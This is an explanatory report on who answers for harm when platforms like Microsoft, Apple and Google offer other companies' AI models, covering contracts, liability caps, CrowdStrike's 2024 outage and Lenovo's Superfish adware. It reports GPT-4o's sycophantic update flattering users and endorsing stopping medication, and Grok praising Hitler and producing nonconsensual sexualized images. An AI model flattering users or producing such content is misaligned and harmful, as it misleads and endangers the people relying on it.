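In September 2025, Microsoft began letting customers use Claude in Researcher, a Copilot agent that compiles reports, and in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Anthropic ran the models on computers outside Microsoft's control, and an administrator had to accept the terms before anyone could use Claude.

Microsoft told customers that its main agreements with them, the Product Terms and the Data Protection Addendum, didn't apply to their use of Claude. Its promises about data location, audits, service levels and copyright claims didn't apply either. Anthropic's commercial terms and data addendum applied instead. *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) quoted this warning on September 26, so Microsoft published it at the launch or very soon after.

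Suppose Copilot's Researcher tool had sent Claude a company's confidential merger plan and Anthropic had mishandled it. The company's claim would have been against Anthropic, under Anthropic's terms, even though the company had bought Copilot from Microsoft.

### Microsoft takes over the contract

On January 7, 2026, Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, a supplier that handles customers' data under Microsoft's contract with them. Microsoft described the new terms, which changed the customer's position as follows:

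| | From September 2025 | From January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract partner for Claude | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| Data duties | Anthropic's addendum | Microsoft's addendum, but processing still falls outside its EU Data Boundary |
| Copyright claims | Microsoft's copyright commitment doesn't apply | The commitment applies in the products it covers, including Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Default setting | Off until an administrator accepts the terms | On for most businesses; off in the EU, the UK and the EFTA countries, such as Norway; unavailable in government clouds |
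| Complaints about answers | Feedback tools exist; recipient unclear | Copilot's feedback form goes to Microsoft; no known duty to tell Anthropic |

The complaint route is the least documented of these. In its guide to early Claude-based agents for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, Microsoft said only that "feedback mechanisms exist" for inaccurate or inappropriate content.

The new status gives customers a clearer claim against Microsoft if their data isn't properly protected. Under EU data protection law, a processor stays liable to its customer if a subprocessor fails to meet its data protection duties. Microsoft also assesses its AI subprocessors' security and privacy before hiring them, monitors them afterwards, and allows them to use the data only to provide the service it hired them for.

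These duties hardly cover the quality of the answers. Claude could invent a theft while summarizing a personnel file even if Anthropic handled the file exactly as the contract requires. Microsoft evaluates the safety of the models in its online services and notes that subprocessors may run their own safety evaluations, but it doesn't explain whether the companies share the results with each other.

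### Who switches the model on

Default settings affect accountability because they determine who chose to use the model. In 2025, an employer that used Claude had deliberately accepted Anthropic's terms. Since January 2026, many employers have had Claude in Copilot because it was on by default and nobody turned it off.

In the spring of 2026, Microsoft introduced a separate setting for Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow that summer. Microsoft says the setting is on by default for European organizations that became customers after March 25, 2026, even though the data leaves the EU Data Boundary, where Microsoft otherwise promises to keep it. Older customers had to check Microsoft's notices to find their default. For those who kept Claude on, processing outside the boundary began on May 4, according to a notice reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel,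 and PowerPoint on by Default*.

In June 2026, Microsoft made OpenAI a subprocessor too, so some Copilot requests can now go to OpenAI's own computers rather than to Azure OpenAI, according to Berry (2026) of the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft. Microsoft (2026) warned administrators that it would automatically turn on the setting that allows this unless they acted before July 24.

Microsoft publishes a list of its subprocessors and lets customers subscribe to updates. But *Why Microsoft's AI Terms Deserve Scrutiny in 2026*, by the licensing consultancy Redress Compliance, argues that Microsoft often changes which outside models its products use without telling business customers directly. The consultancy sells advice on such contracts, so it has an interest in making them sound risky. Still, an employer that reviewed Copilot in 2024 would have approved a product with different suppliers.

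### Claude Fable 5 goes back to Anthropic's terms

Microsoft offers some of Anthropic's newer models as previews, on the condition that Anthropic may store the customer's data. For these models, Microsoft treats Anthropic as an independent processor, and Anthropic's own terms apply again. Microsoft's example is Claude Fable 5, which is off by default and requires an administrator to opt in.

Anthropic keeps requests to and answers from its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days on every platform "for trust and safety purposes", according to a statement quoted in Topedia's *New Microsoft 365 Admin setting to control AI Models in Preview*. Microsoft balked at this policy, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

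In Siri, OpenAI gave up storing some users' requests, which probably made misuse harder to detect. Anthropic kept its records, but Microsoft's customers lose Microsoft's data commitments when they use previews of Anthropic's most capable models. Microsoft doesn't make clear whether its copyright commitment still covers these previews. An employer that uses one therefore has less protection from Microsoft than an employer that uses an ordinary Claude model in the same product.

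### One model name, several contracts

Copilot Studio offers both Claude and xAI's Grok. Microsoft's terms generally cover Claude there, but not Grok. According to Microsoft's *More choice, more flexibility*, xAI's models run outside Microsoft's environment, and the customer's relationship with xAI is "independent of Microsoft." At launch, Grok was off by default and only people in the United States could build with it. Microsoft requires them to accept xAI's terms first.

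The positions are reversed in Microsoft Foundry (formerly Azure AI Foundry), the catalogue where software developers choose hosted models. Microsoft hosts Grok there and bills customers for it, while Anthropic runs Claude and processes the requests, according to an answer on Microsoft's support forum.

| Model and product | Who runs the model | Whose data terms apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models in Copilot, through Azure OpenAI | Microsoft | Microsoft's |
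| OpenAI models in Copilot, with OpenAI as subprocessor | OpenAI | Microsoft's |
| Claude in Copilot, since January 2026 | Anthropic | Microsoft's |
| Claude Fable 5 preview in Copilot | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
| Claude in Foundry | Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic's |
| Grok in Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft's |
| Grok in Copilot Studio | xAI | xAI's |

Suppose a bank builds a customer-service agent on Grok, and the agent insults someone. The bank would probably take the matter to Microsoft if it got Grok from Foundry, but to xAI if it used Copilot Studio. The person who complained to the bank would not know which service the bank had used.

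### Microsoft holds back Grok 4

Microsoft added Grok 3 and a smaller version to its catalogue on May 19, 2025, with a free two-week preview (Sambasivam, 2025, *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry*). The catalogue already had about 1,900 models, according to *Microsoft will host Elon Musk's Grok in its cloud* (Axios, 2025). *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (Warren, 2025) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pushed for the deal and that Grok arrived just in time for the company's developer conference.

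On July 8, Grok's account on X praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." xAI apologized and blamed an update to software "upstream of the @grok bot," which it said was independent of the language model. The update was active for 16 hours, according to the company's statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that an outdated instruction in the system prompt had led Grok to copy the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones.

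A model's training affects how it reacts to an instruction. The models that Neumann and colleagues tested reacted quite differently to the same system prompts, so another model with Grok's instructions might have been rude without praising Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) notes that xAI had recently told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect," and concludes that training likely played a role as well. If the instructions alone explained Grok's posts, Microsoft's customers had little reason to worry, because a model hosted on Azure doesn't receive X's instructions.

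Microsoft was then preparing to offer Grok 4, which xAI released on July 9. According to Warren's unnamed sources, the posts alarmed people at Microsoft, which spent July red-teaming the model. One source called some early results "very ugly." Microsoft usually offers new OpenAI models on the day they come out, but it planned to give Grok 4 to only a handful of customers at first. Microsoft declined to comment on the record.

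Microsoft's publications later supported part of this account. Microsoft opened Grok 4 to customers in late September, nearly twelve weeks after xAI released it. Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* describes a month of joint safety work with xAI and a content filter that was on by default. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *Grok 4* (2025), reports that the company's evaluations found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and sold directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests.

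Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available in February 2026 and added Grok 4.1 Fast, again warning of increased risks. This time it included a safety prompt that customers can't turn off, according to *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (Moneypenny, 2026).

Platforms rarely publish bad safety results for models they sell. The warning lets a customer pick a safer model, and the delay gave Microsoft time to test. But Microsoft also uses the entry to tell customers to run their own evaluations, since its filter may miss some kinds of harm. A large bank can do that, but a five-person company probably can't do it well. The people who talk to that company's chatbot are unlikely to read Microsoft's catalogue. If one of them sued, the warning might help Microsoft show that it had informed its customer, but it would also be evidence that Microsoft knew about the risk.

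### Apple, Google and Grok's sexualized images

App stores have less control over a model than a cloud platform does. Apple can't add a system prompt to the Grok app or filter Grok's answers, but it can reject an update or remove the app from the App Store, the only official store for iPhone apps in most countries.

In early January 2026, people used Grok to produce large numbers of sexualized images of real women, and in some cases children, without their consent. Three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Musk dealt with the problem (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Neither company removed them.

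Apple acted in private. In a January 30 letter to the senators, it wrote that it had found both apps in violation of its rules and demanded a plan for better moderation. It rejected the first update because the changes "didn't go far enough." It then accepted a new version of X but rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. After further changes, Apple concluded that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it. The public learned of this only when NBC News obtained the letter, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

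The threat probably had some effect, since xAI introduced restrictions on image editing during the same weeks. But lawmakers and advocacy groups were also pressing xAI and the app stores at the time, so it is hard to tell how much Apple contributed. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* reported that in April, NBC News still found dozens of new cases from the previous month, though far fewer than in January.

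Apple may have had a legal reason to seek changes to Grok rather than remove it. xAI was already suing Apple for allegedly shutting Grok out of the iPhone, and removing the app would have given xAI another grievance. Nothing in the reported parts of Apple's letter suggests that the lawsuit influenced its decision.

Google's rules for its Play Store also prohibited this kind of app. *Apps like Grok are explicitly banned under Google’s rules* argued that the rules described Grok almost exactly. At that point Google had taken no visible action, though it may have contacted xAI privately, as Apple did. Google still rated the app as suitable for teenagers. X had limited image editing to paying users, but the separate Grok app had no such limit.

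Approving an app once isn't enough if its developer can change it later. In November 2026 the senators wrote to Apple and Google again, about apps made for digitally undressing people. Some developers add the feature after their app passes review, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office in *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of 'Nudify' Apps* (2026). Chatbots are even harder to police because a developer can change the model on its own servers without submitting an update to the store. Both stores still carried Grok in early December, according to the campaigner Jenna Sherman in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026).

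### Indemnities, caps and use policies

Refusing a model or adding a filter can prevent harm. Once harm has happened, the contract helps determine which company pays.

Microsoft's copyright commitment, which it extended to Claude in January 2026, is an indemnity. If a publisher sues a business over text that Copilot wrote, Microsoft promises to defend the business and pay what the business loses, on conditions such as leaving the product's filters on. Microsoft announced the commitment in September 2023, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises to business customers by the end of that year. All four promises concerned copyright or other intellectual property, and none covered defamation by a model or harm caused by its advice, such as a house fire.

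The difference makes some sense because the developer chooses the training data and can do more than the customer to reduce the risk of copying, while the harm from wrong advice depends heavily on how the customer uses the model. But some faults come from training and would appear in any product, so these reasons don't justify leaving out every harmful answer.

A liability cap limits how much a customer can recover on claims that an indemnity doesn't cover. Business software contracts often set it at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. A small company that pays $20,000 a year for a model might recover no more than $20,000, even if a fault in the model causes far larger losses. Larger customers can negotiate a higher cap, and many contracts exempt indemnities from the cap.

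A use policy forbids certain uses of a model, and it can also make the customer responsible for the model's output. Microsoft's entry for Grok 4 tells customers to use safety instructions and Microsoft's content filter to manage the model's behavior and comply with its code of conduct. For Grok 4.1, Microsoft expects customers not to tamper with the built-in safety prompt. If a customer's app produces explicit text, Microsoft could therefore accuse the customer of violating the code of conduct, even though its own tests had found that Grok 4 was prone to producing harmful content.

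### A $50 million loss

Microsoft's contracts with Anthropic and xAI are secret, so this example uses an invented one. A platform builds a home-repair assistant on another company's model. The model gives wrong wiring instructions, several houses burn down, and the platform pays the owners $50 million. Its contract caps the developer's liability at $10 million. The developer also indemnifies the platform, but only for copyright claims, and those payments don't count toward the cap.

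| Situation | Developer pays | Platform bears |
|---|---|---|
| Fires; the developer kept all its promises | $0 | $50 million |
| Fires; the developer skipped a safety test it had promised, and this caused the loss | $10 million | $40 million |
| A copyright claim of the same size instead of fires | $50 million | $0 |
| Fires; the contract also has an uncapped safety indemnity | $50 million | $0 |

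The copyright indemnity doesn't help the platform after the fires. The platform can recover part of its loss only if it proves that the developer broke the contract, and even then it bears 80% of the loss. With a safety indemnity that covers harmful answers, the platform wouldn't need to prove a breach.

The homeowners didn't sign this contract, so the cap doesn't limit what they can claim. They could sue the developer directly for the full $50 million. Courts don't always enforce caps between companies, and even an uncapped indemnity is worth only what the developer can afford to pay.

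The terms also affect how much each company spends on preventing fires. Suppose this $50 million loss has a 10% chance of happening, and the developer could halve that chance with $1 million of extra testing. The testing would reduce the expected loss by $2.5 million (5% of $50 million), which is more than it costs. With the $10 million cap, the developer saves at most $500,000 (5% of $10 million) and has no financial reason to pay for the testing. With an uncapped safety indemnity, it saves the full $2.5 million.

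The same indemnity gives the platform less reason to be careful. Suppose the platform could also halve the risk by spending $1 million on a filter for questions about wiring. If it expects to bear $40 million of the loss, the filter saves it $2 million. If the developer has promised to pay for everything, the filter saves it nothing, not counting damage to its reputation.

A contract could deal with this by splitting the loss. If each company bore half, whichever acted first would spend $1 million to save itself $1.25 million, though each might wait for the other. The developer could also exclude losses caused by the platform switching off a filter or ignoring a warning. The companies would then need records of which filters were on and who had warned whom, so that they could settle disputes about those facts.

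## Updates pushed to another firm's users: CrowdStrike in 2024 and GPT-4o in 2025

A supplier can keep changing its part of a product long after the contract is signed, and the changes may reach millions of people who have never dealt with the supplier. On July 19, 2024, for example, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Microsoft estimated the number at 8.5 million. Nine months later, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, and withdrew it within days.

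### How one file crashed the computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches a computer for signs of an attack. Its main component, the sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where one mistake can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong.

CrowdStrike updates the Falcon sensor itself in numbered releases. Between releases, it sends out small files describing patterns of suspicious activity, so that the sensor can recognize new attacks without new program code.

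In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of its sensor that could detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. Each pattern for this feature had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch caused no harm for months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value.

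On July 19, CrowdStrike sent two more patterns, one of which had a specific criterion in the 21st field. The next time Windows reported activity of this kind, the sensor tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20. This made it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't received it yet. But the sensor loads early when Windows starts, so many affected machines crashed at every restart and couldn't download a fix. Technicians had to repair them one at a time. By July 29, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

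### Six chances to catch the fault

CrowdStrike did test its software, but none of its checks caught the mismatch:

| Stage | Why the fault got through | What CrowdStrike changed |
|---|---|---|
| Building the sensor | Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values | Added the comparison, in use from July 27 |
| Development tests | All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests every field with a specific criterion |
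| Validating the pattern file | The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values | Planned a new check for August 19 |
| Stress test | CrowdStrike tested an early pattern but not each later one | Tests every new pattern |
| Reading the file on the customer's computer | The sensor didn't check that a 21st value existed | Added the check on July 25 |
| Release | There was no staged rollout for these files | Releases each file to successively larger groups |

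Several of these checks missed the same error. The validator used the same mistaken definition as the people who wrote the patterns, and the tests used the same harmless wildcard as the first patterns sent to customers. Those early patterns worked, which must have made the feature look safer than it was.

A staged rollout would have helped because it can catch faults that nobody predicted. CrowdStrike had a reason to skip it, since customers are exposed to new attacks while they wait for a pattern file. But this fault appeared the next time Windows reported the relevant activity, so even a short trial on a small group of computers would probably have revealed it.

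Customers could keep the sensor on an older release, but they still received new pattern files. CrowdStrike has since let customers choose where and when to install them. A business that stays on one version of an AI model could have the same problem, because the provider may still change the guardrails around it.

### CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Delta

Delta Air Lines canceled 7,000 flights and took longer to recover than its competitors. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that Delta depended on Windows more than other airlines did and that CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice (Fortune, 2024). CrowdStrike replied that its chief executive had contacted Bastian to offer help and got no answer. Delta also threatened Microsoft with a claim. Microsoft's lawyers answered that Delta had turned down Microsoft's free help and apparently hadn't modernized its computer systems.

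Microsoft had certified CrowdStrike's sensor for Windows, but it hadn't written the faulty file. CrowdStrike submits each new Windows version of the sensor for certification, along with the current pattern files. Certification therefore couldn't catch a fault in a file that CrowdStrike wrote later, just as an app store's review can't catch a feature that a developer adds afterwards.

The US Department of Transportation investigated Delta rather than CrowdStrike. It classified the delays and cancellations as "controllable" by the airline, according to the Wikipedia article *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*. The government closed its investigation in June 2026, iTnews reported in *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

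Passengers were the furthest from the fault and had trouble getting money from either Delta or CrowdStrike. Kim Kruzel, who was stuck in Hawaii for days and paid hundreds of dollars for lodging, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) that Delta had denied a claim for reimbursement. Other passengers sued CrowdStrike for negligence. According to CrowdStrike (2025), a federal court dismissed their case in June 2025 because US airline law overrides state-law claims related to airline services. The passengers have appealed. Delta failed to end a separate class action over refunds, according to 2LT International News.

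### Delta's lawsuit and the liability cap

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on October 25, 2024. Delta says the outage cost it $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, though it saved $50 million on fuel. CrowdStrike filed its own suit to limit what it might owe.

CrowdStrike's main protection is its contract. Its lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects it to cap any surviving Delta claims "in the single-digit-millions of dollars," according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Under a $5 million cap, for example, a customer could recover at most 1% of a $500 million loss. The lawyer and security executive Ilia Kolochenko told Security Management that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap such damages, which can leave a customer with only "a nominal victory in court."

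Delta's gross negligence claim is especially important because courts are often less willing to enforce a liability cap when a company has been grossly negligent. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let the claim proceed, noting Delta's argument that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. Kolochenko had considered Delta's negligence claim a long shot and may still be right, because at this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would be enough if true, and Delta still has to prove them.

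Ellerbe also allowed a computer trespass claim. CrowdStrike argued that its subscription agreement authorized it to access and update Delta's systems. But Delta alleges that CrowdStrike secretly changed how it delivered updates to avoid regulatory scrutiny, and the court found that allegation enough for the claim to proceed, ch-aviation reported. Reports differ on what remains of the fraud claims. KSL reports that a narrowed version survived, while Transportation Today reports that two of them, for intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission, are out of the case.

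The trespass claim would probably be of little use to a platform that sends requests to an AI developer's servers, because the developer changes the model on its own computers and never touches the platform's. The platform would need a contract that limits such changes.

CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report filed in March 2026, lists the Delta case as still in discovery, when the two sides collect evidence from each other. A shareholder lawsuit over the outage had ended in CrowdStrike's favor that January. Over two years, the company recorded about $178 million in outage-related expenses, after insurance. It also offered settlements to some customers, but it calls the amount immaterial and expects insurance to cover all of it.

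Some customers may have recovered their losses in other ways. United Airlines' cyber insurer refused to pay for the outage, telling a court that third parties had already compensated the airline in full (Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*). The insurer would benefit if the court accepted that argument.

Like the AI companies' copyright promises, CrowdStrike's usual indemnity covers intellectual property claims, so it wouldn't help Delta either.

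### Microsoft's rules for security vendors

After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to work with Microsoft on safer access to the Windows kernel, SecurityWeek reported. In November 2024, Microsoft announced that members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its program for antivirus companies, would have to release updates to one group of computers at a time and monitor the results. From April 2025, the program also required them to test their incident response plans.

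In June 2025 Microsoft said it would give some vendors a preview of a way to run security software outside the kernel. Moving the software out of the kernel limits the damage a bad file can do to each computer, whereas a staged rollout limits how many computers receive the file.

Microsoft could impose these conditions because security vendors need its cooperation to work well on Windows. Apple or Microsoft could similarly require an AI developer to release model updates in stages, though it isn't public whether either has done so.

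### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

OpenAI's faulty update was harder to recognize because nothing crashed. OpenAI rolled it out over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. An OpenAI employee called it the company's fastest update yet to the main GPT-4o line, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025).

Users soon noticed that ChatGPT praised almost anything, a behavior AI researchers call sycophancy. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user it was "proud" of them for coming off their medication. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

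OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal, which scored the model's answers during training based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably encouraged flattery. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

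The tests before release gave mixed results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good, but none that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly about malicious users, so flattery of an ordinary user fell largely outside them |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy |
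| Trial with a small number of users | These users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI had to choose between its testers' unease and the good numbers. It went with the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call."

OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update with users in a kind of staged rollout, a step CrowdStrike skipped, but it misread the result. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and a flattering model can do well on that measure while giving worse advice. A crash is much easier to detect because users don't rate it favorably.

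Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, made a similar criticism in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025). He wrote that the company hadn't run the right tests and definitely should have tested for sycophancy. He also asked what such tests would have shown, which is a fair question because OpenAI would still have had to decide how much flattery was too much.

OpenAI's repair was quicker than CrowdStrike's, and users didn't have to fix anything themselves. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. Mikhail Parakhin, who had run Microsoft's web services during the trouble with Bing, suggested that prompting can only partly fix such behavior because training embeds it in the model (The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about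 tone* (2025)). On Monday OpenAI started restoring the previous version, first for free users and then for paying ones, which took about 24 hours.

The model's flattery may still have done damage that a rollback can't undo. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. If someone stopped taking a medicine because of an answer on Saturday, restoring the old model on Monday didn't correct that advice. OpenAI's accounts don't mention contacting people who had received bad advice.

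OpenAI promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a release, to add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The programmer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second account to a good outage postmortem. That praise is fair, although outsiders can't check most of the account.

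### Did the update reach partner products?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that any partner's product received the flattering version. In its two accounts, OpenAI describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and doesn't name any other company's product.

Reports conflict on whether the update reached OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Neowin reported on April 25 that the update wasn't available there yet. The Decoder reported the next day that one model name in the API, chatgpt-4o-latest, still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. Both could be true if OpenAI normally updated that name later than ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* fit this explanation, since the entry for a March 2025 update mentions the API and the one for April doesn't. If OpenAI did pass the update on, any app that used this name would have switched to the updated model without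 its developer doing anything.

Siri could plausibly have received the GPT-4o update, because its ChatGPT extension used GPT-4o at the time and OpenAI ran the model. Neither Apple nor OpenAI has published which version Siri's users got that weekend. Microsoft's Copilot is less likely to have received the update, because it got its OpenAI models through Azure, which normally offers fixed versions. Microsoft would have had to adopt the new version within days.

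Even a platform that followed OpenAI's release notes would have had little warning. In the April 25 entry, OpenAI promised a more "intuitive and effective" model, with subtle changes to how it responded. In August 2024, OpenAI had said in the same notes that it couldn't specify exactly how an updated model's answers differed, because measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. A contract can require a developer to announce every update, but the platform may not be able to work out from the notice what to test.

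### Fixed versions and retirement dates

A business can avoid unexpected changes through version pinning, which means staying on one fixed version of a model. OpenAI has long offered dated versions for this purpose, alongside names that follow ChatGPT. Willison described one of these names, chatgpt-4o-latest, as an alias for whatever model ChatGPT used. OpenAI says in an August 2026 *Changelog* entry that it will regularly update the model behind its successor, chat-latest, and recommends GPT-5.6 Sol instead for finished products.

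A pinned version doesn't last forever, though, and ChatGPT's own users sometimes get little notice of a retirement:

| Model retired from ChatGPT | OpenAI's announcement | Last day or retirement date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | May 28, 2026 | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | May 28, 2026 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |

These dates apply only to ChatGPT; businesses that use the API follow a separate schedule. OpenAI removed the alias chatgpt-4o-latest from the API on February 17, 2026, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). It released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, 2026, and plans to retire it from ChatGPT's chat feature on December 23, less than six months later (Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*).

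The large cloud providers have generally given businesses more time. According to its 2025 documentation, Microsoft offered Azure customers three settings for OpenAI models: upgrade when a new default version arrives, upgrade only when the current version expires, or never upgrade automatically. With the last setting, the customer's product would stop working when Microsoft retired the version. Microsoft promised at least 60 days' notice for finished models and 30 for previews. Amazon's Bedrock service promised at least six months' notice, and Google's cloud typically retired a fixed version of Gemini about a year after its release. These rules change often, so the current terms may differ.

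Pinning also keeps a model's faults in place. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back after users objected. OpenAI considered GPT-5 safer in one respect, because it reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. The users who objected had reasons to keep GPT-4o anyway, including familiarity, but a platform that pins a model makes this choice for users who may not know about it.

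A platform could accept urgent guardrail changes immediately but test a new model for several weeks before adopting it, since neither automatic updates nor pinning suits every change. It would need the right to return to the previous version, and the developer would have to keep that version running. The CrowdStrike outage is a reason to do at least some testing of urgent changes, because the file that crashed Windows was meant to protect customers from new attacks.

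### A release to 1% of users

A hypothetical assistant answers 10 million requests a day, and one answer in 10,000 is harmful. The developer then releases an update that raises the rate to five in 10,000, though nobody knows this yet.

| Per day | Release to everyone | Release to 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the new version | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Harmful answers expected at the old rate | 1,000 | 10 |
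| Harmful answers after the update | 5,000 | 50 |
| Extra harmful answers | 4,000 | 40 |
| Reports, if users report 5% of harmful answers | 250, compared with 50 before | 2.5, compared with 0.5 before |

If automated monitoring catches every harmful answer, the developer will see about 50 on the first day instead of 10. That increase is far too large to be chance, so the developer can stop the release after 40 extra harmful answers rather than 4,000.

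In June 2025, OpenAI similarly withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model that was meant to improve the length of answers. It did so less than a week after the release, because its automated tools had found an increase in flagged content (OpenAI).

Complaints take longer to reveal a fault. Suppose the developer investigates whenever it gets three or more reports in a day. If a fault raises the average from 0.5 reports a day to 2.5, the developer will miss it on more than half of all days. Without the fault, the developer will still get a false alarm on about 1.4% of days, so a company that tracks 100 kinds of harm separately would have more than one false alarm a day on average.

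Waiting five days gives the developer a clearer answer, because it can expect 12.5 reports if the update is bad and 2.5 if it isn't. With a threshold of eight reports, the developer would catch a bad update about 93% of the time and wrongly flag one that isn't bad about 0.4% of the time. By then a bad update will have caused about 200 extra harmful answers, still far fewer than a full release causes in one day. These figures assume that people report promptly and independently, but a single viral post could prompt many reports about a harmless quirk.

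A larger trial detects the fault sooner, but not with less harm. With 10% of users, the developer would collect the same number of reports in half a day, after the same 200 extra harmful answers. A smaller trial does less harm during a delay. If people take two days to complain, or managers take two days to decide, this adds 80 harmful answers with 1% of users and 800 with 10%.

Pinning a model version can do harm when the update it delays is a repair. Suppose the current model gives five harmful answers in 10,000 and a new version would reduce this to one. At 10 million answers a day, a platform that tests the new version for 30 days before adopting it allows 120,000 harmful answers that the repair would have prevented. Waiting might still be right, because the new version could have a worse fault of its own, but the platform should consider those harmful answers when it decides.

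A partnership makes the reports harder to interpret. If half go to the platform and half to the developer, each company expects 1.25 reports a day from a bad update and 0.25 from a good one. Each would need ten days instead of five to collect the same evidence, unless they pool their reports. They would also have to know which users had the new version. The complaints that Apple shares with OpenAI may not include that information.

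A developer might also test the update on its own app before sending it to partners. That would catch a fault that appears everywhere, but it could miss one that depends on a partner's system prompt or on how people use the partner's product. So Microsoft would still want to test a new model on a small share of Copilot's users, even if millions of people had already used it in ChatGPT.

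## Lenovo's adware and Snapchat's My AI: regulators and the firm that sells the product

In the view of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a company that passes a supplier's software on to its customers may have a legal duty to test it first. On September 5, 2017, the FTC (2017) announced that it and 32 US states had settled charges against the computer maker Lenovo over laptops that carried an advertising program written by another company.

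### How VisualDiscovery read encrypted pages

The program, VisualDiscovery, came from Superfish, a company in Palo Alto, California. In August 2014, Lenovo began selling some laptop models with it preinstalled. When a user moved the cursor over a product picture on a shopping site, the program showed ads for similar-looking products from Superfish's retail partners.

Lenovo helped shape the program, according to the FTC's complaint. VisualDiscovery was a customized version of an existing Superfish product, and Lenovo required it to work in several browsers, including any the buyer installed later. To do this, Superfish licensed a tool from a third company, Komodia. The tool also let the program put ads on encrypted pages.

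Encryption normally prevents this kind of interference. A bank's website sends the browser a digital certificate to prove its identity. The browser accepts the certificate if it comes from an issuer the computer trusts, and otherwise warns the user. VisualDiscovery added Superfish to the laptop's trusted issuers. The software could then intercept and decrypt all traffic between the browser and the bank, and encrypt it again with its own certificate, which the browser accepted.

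The program could therefore see passwords, Social Security numbers, medical information and emails. It sent Superfish only some of what it could see, such as the addresses of the pages people visited and the text beside pictures on shopping sites, but Superfish could have collected more at any time.

It also made the laptops easier to attack. VisualDiscovery didn't properly check a website's certificate before replacing it, so a fake bank site with an invalid certificate could look genuine to the browser. Every laptop also used the same secret key, protected by the password "komodia," which researchers cracked in less than an hour. With that key, an attacker on an airport's Wi-Fi network could have posed as the bank of any traveler with an affected laptop.

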